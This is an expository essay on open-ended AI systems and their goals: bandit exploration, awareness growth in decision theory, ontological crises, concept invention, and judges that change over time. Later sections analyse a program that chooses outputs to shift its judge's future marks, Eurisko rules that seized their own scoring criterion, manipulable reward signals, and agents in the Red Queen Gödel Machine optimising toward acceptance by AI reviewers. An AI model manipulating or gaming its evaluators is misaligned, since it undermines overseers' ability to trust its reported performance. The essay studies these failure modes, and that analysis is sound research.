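Thompson sampling is a standard method for bandit problems. At each step, the agent draws one complete guess about the facts at random, weighted by how probable it considers each guess, and takes the action that would be best if that guess were true. It tries uncertain actions often at first and less often as it learns.

In the insatiable bandit, a complete guess assigns a value to every feature on the endless list. About 16 per cent of the untested features get a positive value, so the best chair for that guess would have infinitely many features. The program may select only finitely many, and for any finite selection there is a better one with more features, so Thompson sampling finds no best action.

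If the program can choose only among the first M features, it has a best choice, but the results can be terrible. It adds every untested feature that it guesses is worth adding, and the real values of those features still average −1. With a thousand untested features, it adds about 159 of them and loses about 159 on average. The loss grows without limit as M increases. Keeping M small and fixed limits the loss, but it also limits how much the program can learn, because it never needs more than M bits to choose among the combinations of M features.

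Zhu and Van Roy's variant, truncated Thompson sampling, lets M grow over time. Their proof divides time into blocks of 1, 2, 4, 8 steps and so on. Within each block, the program runs ordinary Thompson sampling on a fixed number of features proportional to the block's length. Each block is long enough for the program to learn which of its features are worth having, and the next block has about twice as many. The total reward then grows in proportion to T², so the reward at each step rises roughly in proportion to time, and the average bit-equivalent grows in proportion to T. Zhu and Van Roy also prove that no agent can make this average grow at a faster rate.

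The proof is about the very long run. Its constants allow only about one feature per 20,000 steps in a block, although a less cautious schedule might also work. Zhu and Van Roy acknowledge that having to choose the schedule in advance could make the method fragile in practice. They describe it as a sanity check on the idea that an agent in an open-ended environment should keep expanding what it tries to learn.

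### Endless learning with a limited reward

De Blanc's theorem doesn't apply to this bandit, even though its rewards have no upper limit, because the program considers only one family of environments, with normally distributed values, instead of every computable one. Expected rewards are therefore finite for every allowed choice.

Open-endedness doesn't require unbounded reward either. In another version, Zhu and Van Roy pass the sum S of the selected values through a logistic function, so the reward is 1/(1 + e⁻ˢ) and always lies between 0 and 1. They prove that this environment is still open-ended. For simplicity, the proof omits noise and uses an agent that tries one new feature at each step and keeps the good ones. The gap between the agent's expected reward and 1 shrinks exponentially, and by their formula it is at most about 0.013 after 100 steps and 0.00004 after 200. The agent needs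 at least 2 more bits of information each time it halves the gap, so it never stops needing information, even though its reward can hardly rise any further.

Whether a program would keep learning depends on its discount factor, γ. In the original version without noise, trying a feature loses 1 now and gains 0.083 at every later step. At γ = 0.9, the later gains are worth only 0.083 × 9 = 0.75, so the program would never try a feature and would build plain chairs forever, even though the environment rewards endless learning. The gains exceed the loss once γ is above about 0.923, so a program with γ = 0.95 would always do better to try another feature than to stop learning.

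With the limited reward, γ has to be higher for the program to keep trying unknown features. Close to the upper limit, trying one multiplies the remaining distance by about 4.5 for one step, and knowing its value reduces the distance by about 6 per cent from then on. The reductions make up for the initial loss after about 61 steps, so γ has to be above about 0.984. This threshold is the same at any small distance from the limit, so a program with γ = 0.99 would never stop. But the gains and losses become tiny as the distance shrinks. When it is 0.00004, subtracting 0.001 from the reward for each trial would be enough to end the learning.

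These cases show that a fixed reward can sustain endless learning. The reward for a given chair never changes, and with a suitable discount factor every history has a finite expected value, so the program can satisfy all four von Neumann–Morgenstern axioms. It keeps learning because there is always more to learn that would raise its reward. It doesn't need a novelty score, whose value for a given chair would depend on the archive.

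For the same reason, the result doesn't quite cover the chair designer. The insatiable bandit gives the full reward again when the designer repeats a chair. Successive chairs differ mainly by accumulating features, which might disappoint someone who wanted interesting new chairs. If repeats were worth less, the reward would depend on the history, and the environment would no longer be a bandit. Zhu and Van Roy's definition applies only to bandits, and they leave environments that have states or change over time to future work. The definition also excludes a program that makes new designs by altering old ones, since the program's earlier choices determine what it can build next.

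The example also assumes a very favorable world. That world has infinitely many features that don't interfere with one another, and a chair can have any finite number of them. The program starts with the complete list of features and a correct probability distribution for the value of each one.

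## Valuing outputs nobody has conceived of

The insatiable bandit starts with a complete list of features, and the von Neumann–Morgenstern theorem starts with a fixed set of outcomes. But an open-ended program is valuable largely because it produces things nobody had thought of. A furniture maker in 1900 could have ranked every chair in his catalogue, and every lottery over those chairs, without having any view on inflatable ones. Once he hears of inflatable chairs, he needs preferences over a larger set of options. The axioms apply to both his old and new preferences, but they don't determine how the new ones should relate to the old.

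### The uses of an engine block

Roli, Jaeger and Kauffman (2022), in *How Organisms Come to Know the World*, argue that no algorithm can deal with uses that nobody has foreseen. Their example is an engine block, which engineers design to drive a car. It can also serve as the chassis of a tractor or as a paperweight, its cylinder bores can hold bottles of wine, and one of its corners can crack a coconut. The argument goes roughly like this:

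1. The uses of an object depend on the goals and abilities of whoever has it, and these keep changing. Nobody can therefore list all its uses in advance.
2. One use doesn't follow logically from another. A paperweight only has to be heavy, so knowing that the block makes a good paperweight doesn't tell anyone that it has hard, sharp corners.
3. An algorithm works by deduction from the objects, properties and rules that its programmers gave it.
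4. An algorithm can therefore find only the uses that were already implicit in what it was given.

Roli and colleagues accept that a planning program could work out the coconut trick if its programmers gave it three facts: the block has rigid, sharp corners, such corners break breakable things, and coconuts are breakable. But they argue that the program would then not have discovered anything new. They conclude that algorithms can achieve neither artificial general intelligence nor truly open-ended evolution. In their view, living things can find new uses because they have needs and goals of their own.

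The paper is mainly about finding uses, but its argument would also apply to ranking them. If a program can't represent a use, it seems unable to give that use a value.

### Rules and lists

The fact that nobody can list the uses doesn't show that no algorithm can deal with them. A program that counts the characters in a text gives a number for every possible text, including those nobody has written. Its programmer didn't need a list of texts, because the rule works on any text. The counts also give a complete and transitive ranking of all possible texts.

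Roli and colleagues would probably answer that a new text only recombines old letters. They compare a program's possibilities to a set of LEGO bricks, and point out that once we have sticky tape and a cutter, we can no longer define the pieces in advance. But a file of coordinates can describe a cut brick as precisely as a whole one. The more serious problem is that the file doesn't contain what the object is good for.

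A rule can assign value to unforeseen uses of an object if it scores results. Roli and colleagues imagine a robot that has to open coconuts using only an engine block. Suppose it gets a reward of 1 whenever a coconut is open. This rule gives full value to smashing the coconut on a corner of the block or tipping the block over onto it, although nobody listed either method. Roli and colleagues object that the robot can't tell which properties of the block matter, and that its first steps may bring no measurable improvement, so success would depend on luck. That may be true, but it is a difficulty with finding a method, and the rule would still assign the same value to an open coconut.

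The third step of the argument is also weaker than it looks. A learning program's code and data together determine what it does, and the data come from the world. A camera has a fixed number of pixels, yet it can record objects that its makers never imagined. Roli and colleagues reply that the designers of a learning system still choose its variables and the function it maximises. This reply preserves a narrower version of their argument. The coconut rule assigns value to every way of opening a coconut, but none to using the block to hold wine. It can leave the method open only because someone has already specified the purpose. To reward uses for purposes that nobody has yet, an engineer would need a rule that covers purposes in general.

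### What a general rule leaves out

A rule that can score any object may not measure what anyone cares about. Suppose an engineer scores chairs by the weight they can bear divided by their own weight. A wooden chair that weighs 5 kg and holds 150 kg scores 30. An inflatable chair that weighs 1 kg and holds 100 kg scores 100, and an engineer who had never thought of inflatable chairs might be pleased to discover them. But a solid steel cube 10 cm across weighs about 8 kg and can bear roughly 250 tonnes, so it scores over 30,000, even though it would make a poor chair.

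The formula worked well for the chairs the engineer had in mind. Their seats were all about the same size and height, so the formula didn't need to include either. The steel cube is outside that range, so the omission matters. The engineer can add a term for the seat, but a program that searches unfamiliar designs for high scores will tend to find ones that score well because of something else the formula leaves out.

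A program that followed the original rule would have coherent preferences and would rank steel cubes near the top. Extending preferences to artefacts nobody has conceived of is therefore easy, but it is much harder to extend them in a way the engineer would endorse on seeing the results.

### When the list of possibilities grows

A rule makes a list of outputs unnecessary, but decision theorists have also studied how an agent should respond when its list of possibilities grows. Standard Bayesian learning only removes possibilities. If the program learns that a chair is not made of oak, it drops the oak possibilities and scales up the probabilities of the rest. Awareness growth, which means conceiving of a possibility that one could not have listed before, needs a different way of updating.

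In *Reverse Bayesianism*, Karni and Vierø (2010) construct states of the world from acts and consequences, with each state specifying which consequence each act would have. Suppose the chair program knows two techniques, bending and weaving, and two results, a chair that holds and a chair that collapses. There are four states: both techniques work, only bending works, only weaving works, or neither does. If the program discovers a third possible result, a chair that rocks, the number of states rises to 3 × 3 = 9, including the original four. If it instead discovers a third technique, gluing, each original state splits in two according to whether a glued chair would hold, giving 2 × 2 × 2 = 8 states. Philosophers call the first kind of growth expansion and the second refinement.

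After an expansion, the old probabilities have to shrink to make room, and Karni and Vierø's rule is that they keep their ratios. Suppose the program gives a probability of 0.6 to a chair that holds and 0.4 to one that collapses. It then realises that the chair might rock, and gives that a probability of 0.25. The remaining 0.75 is shared out in the old proportions:

0.6 × 0.75 = 0.45

0.4 × 0.75 = 0.30

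The first result is still 1.5 times as likely as the second. If the program later rules out rocking, ordinary Bayesian updating returns its probabilities to 0.6 and 0.4, hence the name "reverse Bayesianism". In a refinement, each old state's probability is divided among its parts, and the ratios between old states again stay the same.

Karni and Vierø derive this rule from preferences. They assume that the agent satisfies the expected-utility axioms at every level of awareness, and for new consequences they add two axioms that connect the levels. Under the first, the agent keeps its ranking of gambles with known probabilities over the old outcomes. Under the second, it keeps its ranking of any two options that have the same result in every new state. Old utilities therefore carry over along with old probability ratios. If a copied stool had a utility of 0, a folding chair 3/4 and a hanging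 chair 1, they can keep those numbers after the program learns of inflatable chairs. Karni, Valenzuela-Stookey and Vierø (2020) give a more general version, in which a discovery can also rule out some of the old states.

The theory doesn't determine the probability of the new state or the utility of the new result. Karni and Vierø defend leaving the probability open by pointing out that ordinary Bayesian theory doesn't determine an agent's prior either. In both cases, we can infer the probabilities from the agent's choices. That is reasonable for an economist observing people, but an engineer has to supply the numbers before the program can choose anything.

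For example, suppose a technique yields a folding chair with probability 0.6 and a stool with probability 0.4. Its expected utility is 0.6 × 3/4 = 0.45, so the program prefers a safe technique worth 0.5. Then it realises that the first technique has a 0.25 chance of producing something new, with utility u. The expected utility becomes

0.75 × 0.45 + 0.25u = 0.3375 + 0.25u

which is more than 0.5 if u is above 0.65. The old probabilities and utilities fix the 0.3375, but the choice depends on u.

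Old rankings also probably should not always survive a discovery. Someone might prefer a folding chair to a rocking chair because it is the most compact seat there is. Once inflatable chairs are invented, this person could reasonably prefer the rocking chair, which violates the axiom about old gambles. We could call "the most compact chair known" a separate outcome, but that again redescribes options to save the axioms, and we need a limit on how often we may do that.

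### The other tenant and the other tails

Mahtani (2020), in *Awareness growth and dispositional attitudes*, criticises a more general version of the rule, which Richard Bradley applies to every proposition the agent was already aware of. In her first example, you are staying with Bob and his landlord, and you hear someone singing in the shower. You give each of them a 0.5 probability of being the singer. Bob is the only tenant you know of, so the proposition that a tenant is singing also gets 0.5. Then you realise there may be another tenant. Bradley's version requires "Bob" and "a tenant" to stay equally likely, which leaves a probability of 0 for the other tenant. It would be more sensible to keep Bob and the landlord equally likely, for example at 0.4 each, and give the other tenant 0.2.

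In her second example, you are about to see a fair coin tossed, and you believe that the tails side always shows a lion. You then realise that some coins have Stonehenge there instead. If you reason as you did about the shower, you will give 0.4 to heads, 0.4 to the lion and 0.2 to Stonehenge, which makes tails more likely than heads merely because you learned about an engraving. But heads and tails should both stay at 0.5, and only the lion should become less likely. The two examples have the same logical structure and the same starting probabilities but need different answers, so Mahtani doubts that any formal restriction on the rule could handle both.

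The examples are about beliefs, but the same problem arises for preferences. Before you thought of Stonehenge, you would have been indifferent between winning $10 on heads and winning $10 on the lion. Afterwards you should prefer the bet on heads. Neither bet pays if Stonehenge comes up, so if Stonehenge counts as a new state, Karni and Vierø's axiom about options that agree in the new states requires you to remain indifferent. Treating Stonehenge as a refinement of tails gives the right answer, but the same treatment in the first example would keep the landlord at 0.5 and make him more likely than Bob. Someone has to decide which kind of growth has occurred before applying the theory.

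Steele and Stefánsson, in *Belief Revision for Growing Awareness*, also deny that the ratio rule is a general requirement of rationality. They describe a cinema that shows one foreign film each evening. You think tonight's film will be a thriller or a comedy, in French or German, and then realise that it could be a drama. If German was twice as likely as French, the rule keeps it twice as likely. This seems right as long as dramas have no bearing on the language. But suppose you believe that any drama would be in French, and you give drama a probability of 0.25. The old possibilities share the remaining 0.75, with 0.5 for German and 0.25 for French. Adding the drama's 0.25 brings French up to 0.5, so the two languages are now equally likely.

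According to Mahtani, Steele and Stefánsson respond by restricting the rule to pairs of propositions for which the new possibilities are evidentially irrelevant. This excludes the French dramas, but the restricted rule still gives the wrong answer for the coin. Heads and the lion are both incompatible with Stonehenge, so they pass the test for irrelevance and must stay equally probable. More generally, Steele and Stefánsson think awareness growth replaces the whole space of possibilities, including how the old propositions relate to one another, so there is no clear boundary between the beliefs a discovery affects and those it doesn't.

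Bradley, quoted by Mahtani, wants agents to "conserve all prior relational beliefs and preferences" when their awareness expands. In the folding chair example, preferences seem to have the same problem as beliefs, because a discovery can change what was good about an old option.

Mahtani's own explanation is that people already have attitudes towards possibilities they have never considered. If you heard the other tenant shout from the shower on your first visit to a communal house, you would be mildly surprised. If you had often stayed there, you would be astonished. She thinks the difference must come from an attitude you already had, which shows up as a disposition to react in a certain way. The same idea fits a program that uses a trained neural network to score drawings, since the network is disposed to give some score to a drawing nobody has made. But Mahtani doesn't try to explain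 cases that may involve radically new concepts, which are the hardest for an open-ended system.

Roussos (2024), in *Awareness revision and belief extension*, draws a different lesson from her examples. He distinguishes how an agent's awareness changes from how it extends its beliefs to the new possibilities, and argues that we need a theory of the first before we can state a rule for the second.

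### A value for "something else"

The program could also reserve some probability in advance for possibilities it does not yet represent. It could begin with 0.45 for a chair that holds, 0.30 for one that collapses and 0.25 for "something else". If it later adds a rocking chair as a possibility, the probability for that comes out of "something else", and the other probabilities can stay the same. Many philosophers consider such catch-all propositions defective. In *The Nature of Awareness Growth*, de Canson rejects this argument against orthodox Bayesianism and holds that the orthodox theory suits awareness growth well because it treats all such growth as refinement.

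An agent must assign "something else" a utility as well as a probability. Karni and Vierø (2016) extend their theory to agents who expect to discover things they can't yet imagine. Such an agent assigns a utility to consequences that it can't describe and that may not exist.

An engineer could estimate this number from experience. If the last 40 surprises from a technique had an average utility of 0.7, the program could use 0.7 for the next one. That is above the 0.65 threshold in the earlier example, so the program would choose the technique that might produce something new. It would prefer one technique to the other without having any preference between the artefacts they might produce.

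The estimate assumes that future surprises will be about as good as past ones, even if they are completely different in kind. It is least reliable when most of the value comes from rare successes. If one surprise in a thousand is worth more than all the others together, there is a 96 per cent chance that a sample of 40 will contain no such surprise.

### When the model of the world changes

So far, the old possibilities have remained recognisable after each discovery. A more drastic change would remove the terms that define the utility function. De Blanc (2011), in *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems*, gives the example of an agent that has to keep a region of space at a certain temperature. Its programmers defined temperature by the movement of atoms. If the agent replaces classical physics with a quantum model that contains no clearly defined atoms, its goal no longer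 has a definite meaning. De Blanc calls this an ontological crisis, because an agent's ontology is the model it uses to describe the world.

His solution is to translate each state of the new model into states of the old one. The translation φ can be uncertain, so it gives a probability φ(o | s) to each old state o when the new state is s. The utility of the new state is then an average of old utilities:

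U_new(s) = Σ φ(o | s) × U_old(o)

To choose φ, de Blanc adds a second translation in the opposite direction and looks for the pair with which each model best reproduces the other's predictions. Suppose we translate a state from the new model into the old one, predict the effect of an action there, and translate the result back. The answer should be close to what the new model predicts directly. The two models should also predict similar observations. The best pair minimizes the sum of these mismatches, each calculated with the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how much one probability distribution differs from another.

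De Blanc tested the method on an agent whose goal is to stand at the right-hand end of a corridor. The agent believes that the corridor has four places, and it can see only whether it is at the left end, at the right end or somewhere between them. It then discovers that there are five places. The search found several local optima (solutions that no small change would improve), and de Blanc reports the best of ten runs. That translation matched the new ends with the old ends, the new second place with the old second, and the new fourth with the old third. It divided the new middle place about equally between the old second and third.

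The first row of values below is for de Blanc's goal. The second row applies his translation to a goal he didn't consider, which is to stand in the third of the four old places.

| Old goal | New place 1 | New place 2 | New place 3 | New place 4 | New place 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right-hand end | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Third place from the left | 0 | 0 | 0.5 | 1 | 0 |

The first result is what most people would expect. The second is right if the programmer wanted the agent one step from the right-hand end, but wrong if the programmer wanted it two steps from the left. In the old corridor these were the same place, so the utility function didn't need to distinguish them, just as the formula for chairs didn't need to mention the seat. De Blanc's method compares how the models behave, so it can't show why the programmer cared about a place.

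De Blanc calls the method ad hoc. It works only for certain models with a finite number of states, assumes the agent's sensors and actions stay the same, and requires too much computation for large models. Another researcher could measure the mismatch differently, or give more weight to observations than to actions, and get a different translation.

The averaging also limits an agent that is supposed to invent things, because an average of old utilities can't be higher than the highest of them. If the best outcome in the old model was a hanging chair, with a utility of 1, nothing in the new model can have a utility above 1, however good it is. Karni and Vierø's theory has no such ceiling, but the engineer must supply the utility of each new outcome.

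An agent can avoid ontological crises if its utility depends only on what it observes, such as the editor's marks, because the set of possible observations stays the same whatever the agent comes to believe about the world. AIXI, the idealised agent mentioned earlier, works this way. De Blanc finds this unsatisfactory because people care about changes in the world, and a reward signal is only a proxy that the agent may try to manipulate. Like the formula for chairs, the marks give every artefact a value, but not necessarily the one people wanted.

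### What makes a new concept worth having

The corridor's extra place came from outside the agent, but an open-ended system would also have to invent new concepts itself. In *Beyond Fixed Representations*, Cao and Yang (2026) use the term "vocabulary gap" for the difficulty of inventing concepts instead of recombining inherited ones. They ask whether a model that knows no mathematics could see five apples, seven chairs and three people, form the concept of number, and use it again later. They think no current system could. The program DreamCoder extracts reusable code from problems it has solved, but people supply its tasks and the test of success.

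Cao and Yang give two conditions for a worthwhile concept. Take a family of tasks F and a limit on how long the system may search. For each task f in F, let L(f) be the length of the shortest solution the system can find within the limit, or infinity if it finds none. Let L′(f) be the same quantity after the system has added the concept.

- Amortised compression: (length of the concept's definition) + (sum of L′(f) over F) < (sum of L(f) over F).
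- Feasibility extension: for some tasks in F, L(f) is infinite but L′(f) is finite.

Suppose the chair program needs 100 bits to describe each of ten chairs. It then defines "hinge" in 60 bits, which shortens each description to 85 bits. The total falls from 1,000 bits to 60 + 850 = 910, so the definition saves more bits than it takes up. With only three chairs, the total would rise from 300 bits to 315. To meet the second condition, the concept must also help the program find something it couldn't reach before, such as a folding table.

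Taken literally, though, the conditions don't work well together. If the program couldn't find the folding table before, L is infinite for that task, and so is the right-hand side of the first condition. Any concept that makes every task solvable then meets that condition, even if it makes the description of every chair longer. But if a single task remains unsolvable, the left-hand side is infinite too, so the concept fails however useful it is. The obvious fix is to apply the first condition only to tasks that the program can solve both with and without the concept.

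### Delay or principle

Both conditions need a family of tasks, but a concept's value may lie in tasks that nobody has thought of. Cao and Yang call the difficulty of judging new concepts the verifier gap, and they distinguish two forms of it. The first is delay, as when a clinical trial takes years to show whether a drug works, although everyone knows from the start what would count as success. In the second, which they consider deeper, present standards can't measure the concept's full value. They argue that concepts such as entropy and the gene proved their worth through theories and technologies that the concepts made possible.

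Much of this second form also looks like delay. "Hinge" may turn out to be most useful for folding stairs, which the program has never considered. Nobody can put folding stairs into F until someone thinks of them, but then the same two conditions apply to the larger family. The standard hasn't changed, because it is a rule that doesn't depend on a fixed list of tasks.

Waiting doesn't help when the concept changes the standard. Suppose the program invents the concept of visual calm and begins to judge chairs by it. A year later it rates its recent chairs much higher than its early ones, so the concept seems to have succeeded. If it had invented playfulness instead, it might now rate a year's worth of playful chairs just as highly. Each concept passes a test it helped to create, and another year of chairs would not settle which was better. Cao and Yang mention a cruder case, Douglas Lenat's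 program Eurisko from the early 1980s, which could revise its own rules of thumb and in which some rules gained control of the criterion used to score them.

The verifier gap therefore only delays evaluation as long as some standard stays fixed, such as whether people choose to sit in the chairs. It is a problem in principle only where every relevant standard changes with the concepts. For delayed results, Cao and Yang suggest easily run substitute tests that the system corrects whenever real outcomes arrive. Where no standard stays fixed, they suggest evaluators that develop along with the concepts.

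Even when the gap is only a delay, the program has to decide today which unproven concepts to keep. Suppose storing a concept reduces utility by 1 unit, and one concept in 200 eventually turns out to be worth 500 units while the rest are worth nothing. The average concept is then worth 2.5 units, more than the 1 unit lost by storing it, so the program should keep them all. Like the utility of "something else", these figures have to come from past discoveries, and they are a guide to future ones only if the program still measures value the same way.

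## When the judge of the outputs changes

When a program's outputs are scored by a judge, its measure of value changes whenever the judge does. After a year of marking chairs, the magazine editor has seen more of them, her taste has shifted, and her employer may have replaced her. A program that aims for high marks from the editor then has a different objective from the one it started with. Whether it still has a goal depends on what, if anything, has stayed the same.

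### Fixed, learning and co-trained judges

A fixed judge applies the same function to every history and new artefact, but its marks can still vary. When the editor gave one folding chair an 8 and later gave a nearly identical one a 2, the history had grown, so she may have used the same function both times. That function is the obvious candidate for the program's goal.

A learning judge changes by a rule that a planner can know in advance. Suppose the editor's mark for stools rises by 1 after every stool she sees, until it reaches 10. A planner who knows this rule and her starting marks can work out how she would mark a chair after any history. The rule and starting marks stay constant, so together they define a single fixed function of the history. But they don't determine the goal, because the same stool might get a 4 in January and a 10 in December, and someone has to decide which mark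 counts.

A co-trained judge learns from the program's outputs while the program learns from the judge's marks. Usually the only way to find out how such a judge will end up marking outputs is to run the training. The training procedure stays constant, along with any outside evidence, such as sales figures, that it uses to correct the judge. Without outside evidence, the program could settle on making plain stools and the judge on giving them full marks, and nothing in the training would count that as a failure.

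### Today's marks and next month's

The economist Robert Strotz described a related problem for people in *Myopia and Inconsistency in Dynamic Utility Maximization* (1955). A person may later want to abandon the plan that seems best to her today, even if everything happens as she expected. Economists call this time inconsistency.

Suppose the program has a knitted chair ready for next month's cover. The editor currently gives the knitted chair a 6 and a folding chair an 8, so the program pays a workshop 0.5 to prepare the folding chair. But the editor is about to spend a month looking at textiles, and will then give the knitted chair a 9 and the folding chair a 5. At that point the program pays another 0.5 to switch back. It ends up with the original chair and is 1 poorer, although the editor approved of each payment at the time. Nobody saw the folding chair, whereas the novelty-seeker that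 paid to rotate its three designs got new displays for its fees.

Learning doesn't always cause this trouble. Suppose the editor gives the knitted chair a 6 only because she doesn't know whether it will sag. There is an even chance that it will hold and be worth 10 to her, or sag and be worth 2. She can find out which by testing it for a month. If she waits, she will choose the knitted chair half the time and get 10, and otherwise choose the folding chair and get 8, for an average of 9. Today's editor would therefore rather leave the decision to next month's editor than insist on the folding chair.

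In this second case, she can't predict which way her ranking will go. If she knew that the test would favour the knitted chair, she would raise its mark today. So if an ideally rational editor can fully foresee a reversal, it must be a change of taste rather than a discovery about the chairs.

Strotz considered two ways to handle such a change. One is to commit in advance, for example by ordering the folding chair under a contract that next month's editor can't cancel. The other is to consider only plans that one will carry out, in which case the program would keep the knitted chair and save both fees. Either way the program avoids the pointless double payment, but committing in advance gives the final say to today's editor instead of next month's.

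### Choosing outputs for their effect on the judge

A program that can predict how its judge will change may also be able to influence that change. The editor's mark for stools, for example, starts at 4 and rises by 1 with every stool she sees, up to 10. Suppose she always gives hanging chairs a 7, there is no penalty for repetition, and the program draws one chair a month for a year.

| Which marks count | Twelve hanging chairs | Twelve stools |
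|---|---|---|
| January's marks for every chair | 84 | 48 |
| The mark each chair gets when the program draws it | 84 | 99 |
| December's marks for every chair | 84 | 120 |

A program that looks only one month ahead always draws a hanging chair, because it would get 7 marks and a first stool would get only 4. A planner that adds up the marks as they arrive draws stools instead. It accepts lower marks for the first three months because the early stools change the editor, who then gives later stools higher marks. It breaks even after seven stools and finishes the year 15 points ahead.

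Each row of the table gives every possible year a single number, so a planner that consistently uses any one row can satisfy the von Neumann–Morgenstern axioms. Coherence therefore doesn't prevent a program from manipulating its judge. Counting only January's marks removes the incentive to manipulate, but it also makes the program ignore anything the editor learns. The totals are the same whether she has come to see real merits in stools or has simply got used to them.

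### Stand-ins for the audience

Many open-ended systems need a judge that can mark thousands of outputs a day, which no editor could do. Hughes and colleagues recommend a stand-in for the observer, which they call a proxy observer, and it could do this work. They note that earlier systems used simple signals for this, such as the size of an agent's errors in predicting its own rewards. They expect large pretrained models to do better because these models have learned a lot about what people find interesting.

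If engineers keep correcting the proxy against the real observer, the real observer's judgement stays constant, and the proxy is only an estimate of it. The two can diverge even if the proxy starts out accurate. Hughes and colleagues point out that a superhuman system with a better memory than ours might still find its own output novel and learnable after people could no longer follow it. They conclude that human observers must take priority for safety. They also consider how to direct an open-ended system towards any objective without ending its open-endedness an unsolved problem.

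OMNI, which Jenny Zhang, Joel Lehman, Kenneth Stanley and Jeff Clune introduced in 2023, uses a language model as the proxy when choosing practice tasks for an agent in a simulated world. A task is more likely to come up if the agent is making learning progress on it and the language model rates it as interesting. Learning progress alone would let through endless trivial variations, such as collecting two pieces of wood, then three, then four. OMNI gives the language model a list of the tasks the agent already does well, and the model judges which others would be worthwhile next.

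OMNI's judge is a language model, and it stays fixed as long as engineers don't retrain or replace it. Its verdicts change as the list of tasks in the agent's record grows, because that list is part of its input. If the supplier replaces the model with a new version, the verdicts on the same list may change for reasons unrelated to the agent's history. An engineer who wants a stable objective therefore has to keep the exact model and prompt as well as the list of tasks.

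### Opponents as judges

In self-play, a program learns a game by playing against copies or earlier versions of itself. The opponent is the judge, because the program is rewarded for beating it, and the opponent improves whenever the program does. Hughes and colleagues list programs that matched or surpassed human players through self-play at games including Go, chess, StarCraft II and Diplomacy.

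Beating the previous version isn't always progress, however. Suppose a program that plays rock, paper, scissors starts with rock. Its successor plays paper, the next plays scissors, and the next returns to rock. Each version always beats the one before it, so the record of wins looks the same as that of a program that keeps improving. The judge who goes by the most striking difference between two chairs would cause the same problem, because a program that only has to beat its latest chair could repeat the same three chairs forever.

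In *Open-ended Learning in Symmetric Zero-sum Games* (2019), David Balduzzi and colleagues proposed evaluating a whole population of players. To compare two populations, they have each play its best mixture of members against the other and take the average result. With 1 for a win and −1 for a loss, rock alone scores −1 against a population containing rock, paper and scissors. Rock and paper together score −1/3, by playing rock a third of the time and paper otherwise, and all three moves score 0. Adding another copy of rock leaves the score at 0, so the new measure records no progress where self-play would record another victory.

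Adding a member cannot lower a population's score against a given rival population, because the population can leave the new member out of its mixture. The measure doesn't remove all cycles, though. An all-rock population still loses to an all-paper one, which loses to an all-scissors one, which loses to the all-rock one. To rank all populations consistently, an engineer can compare each of them with the same rival population, which stays fixed while the individual opponents change.

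In Go, the rules also stay the same, however strange the opponents' style becomes. Furniture has no such rules, so when a judge is trained alongside the population of competing chair designs it scores, no fixed rules keep its standard from changing.

### The Red Queen Gödel Machine

*The Red Queen Gödel Machine* (Iacob, Jovanović and colleagues, 2026) describes a system in which the judges improve along with the agents they judge. The system builds on programs such as the Darwin Gödel Machine, which rewrite their own code and keep the versions that do well on a fixed test. The name refers to the biologist Leigh Van Valen's Red Queen hypothesis that every species has to adapt to competitors that are also evolving.

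The system keeps an archive of workspaces. Each workspace holds the code and prompts for a task agent, such as a writer of scientific papers, and an evaluator, such as a reviewer of those papers. It also contains a meta-agent, which can edit nearly everything in the workspace, including its own instructions. The search works like this:

1. The system freezes one evaluator, which marks the outputs of every task agent until the next checkpoint.
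2. It then repeatedly chooses between making a new workspace and testing an existing one. In most runs, it makes a new one whenever N^0.6 is at least the size of the archive, where N is the number of tests so far. After 1,000 tests that allows about 63 workspaces.
3. To make a workspace, it picks a promising parent and has the meta-agent edit a copy. It judges parents by the pass rate of their whole line of descendants, because an agent's own results are a poor guide to how good its descendants will be.
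4. To test a workspace, it picks the role and task with the fewest results so far and records a pass or a fail.
5. At a checkpoint, it compares the frozen evaluator with others from the archive on a fixed set of examples with known answers, which the researchers call the anchor. A challenger takes over only if it scores strictly higher.
6. After a replacement, it deletes every result that depended on the old evaluator and continues with the new one.

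The checkpoints come at powers of two, so each interval is about twice as long as the last. This keeps the total amount of regrading roughly proportional to the length of the search.

At a checkpoint, each evaluator's score is a cautious estimate of its accuracy. The score is the value that the true accuracy exceeds with 95 per cent probability, given the results so far and assuming that all levels of accuracy were equally likely at the start. An evaluator with 9 correct answers out of 10 gets about 0.64, while one with 80 out of 100 gets more than 0.7. A new evaluator therefore can't take over after a few lucky answers.

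The deletions apply only to results that depended on the old evaluator. A magazine that replaced its editor this way would cross out the old editor's marks for the chairs' beauty but keep the chairs' measured weights. Averaging the two editors' marks would mix two objectives. When Iacob and colleagues kept the old evaluator's marks, replacing the evaluator hardly changed the ranking of workspaces.

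### What keeps the evaluator honest

The anchor is the main safeguard. For the paper reviewer, it consists of real papers with their accept or reject decisions. Half of them were accepted, so a reviewer that accepted everything would pass all of the writer's papers but get only half of the anchor papers right. For a grader of mathematical proofs, the anchor is a set of human-graded proofs. The meta-agent sees results only from a separate set of training examples, and researchers use a third set for the final comparison. The meta-agent also can't edit the scoring code.

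A fixed anchor also limits how far the evaluator can improve. Iacob and colleagues prove that if the system scores evaluators exactly on N equally weighted examples, it can replace the evaluator at most N times, because each replacement must get at least one more answer right. They acknowledge that a good anchor confines evaluators to its own way of distinguishing good work from bad.

To go further, they add an adversarial pool. When a reviewer loses its place, the AI-written papers it had accepted go into the pool, and later reviewers earn credit for rejecting them. The new score is

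½ × (accuracy on accepted papers) + ¼ × (accuracy on rejected papers) + ¼ × (share of the pool rejected)

The pool changes with each replacement, so this score no longer measures the same thing from one checkpoint to the next. It also rewards a reviewer for rejecting every paper in the pool, even though some may be good.

### What the search produced

A run with a fixed reviewer shows why the researchers wanted the judge to change. The reviewer was right about only 78 per cent of the papers in the anchor, yet it eventually accepted all 75 of the writer's validation papers, which left the writer with nothing more to gain from it.

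The main comparisons are between one run of the new system and one run of the same kind of search with a fixed evaluator. A panel of four AI reviewers accepted 21.8 per cent of the papers by the fixed-evaluator writer. It accepted 38.8 per cent of those by the new system's writer found with a similar search budget, and 40.5 per cent of those by the system's best writer, which took about five times the budget to find. One of the four reviewers came from the new system, but without it the best writer's acceptance rate was still higher, at 43.7 per cent compared with 25.7 per cent for the fixed-evaluator writer. No human expert judged the papers, so the result shows that the writer became better at getting papers accepted by AI reviewers, including some it hadn't trained with.

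The reviewer from the fixed-evaluator run accepted AI-written papers at 1.42 to 1.91 times the rate of human ones. The reviewer selected with the adversarial pool accepted about 30 per cent of each, and its accuracy on human papers was 80 per cent, compared with 84 for the reviewer it replaced. Iacob and colleagues say the pool corrected a bias towards AI writing. But equal acceptance rates would be correct only if the two groups of papers were equally good, and nobody checked whether they were.

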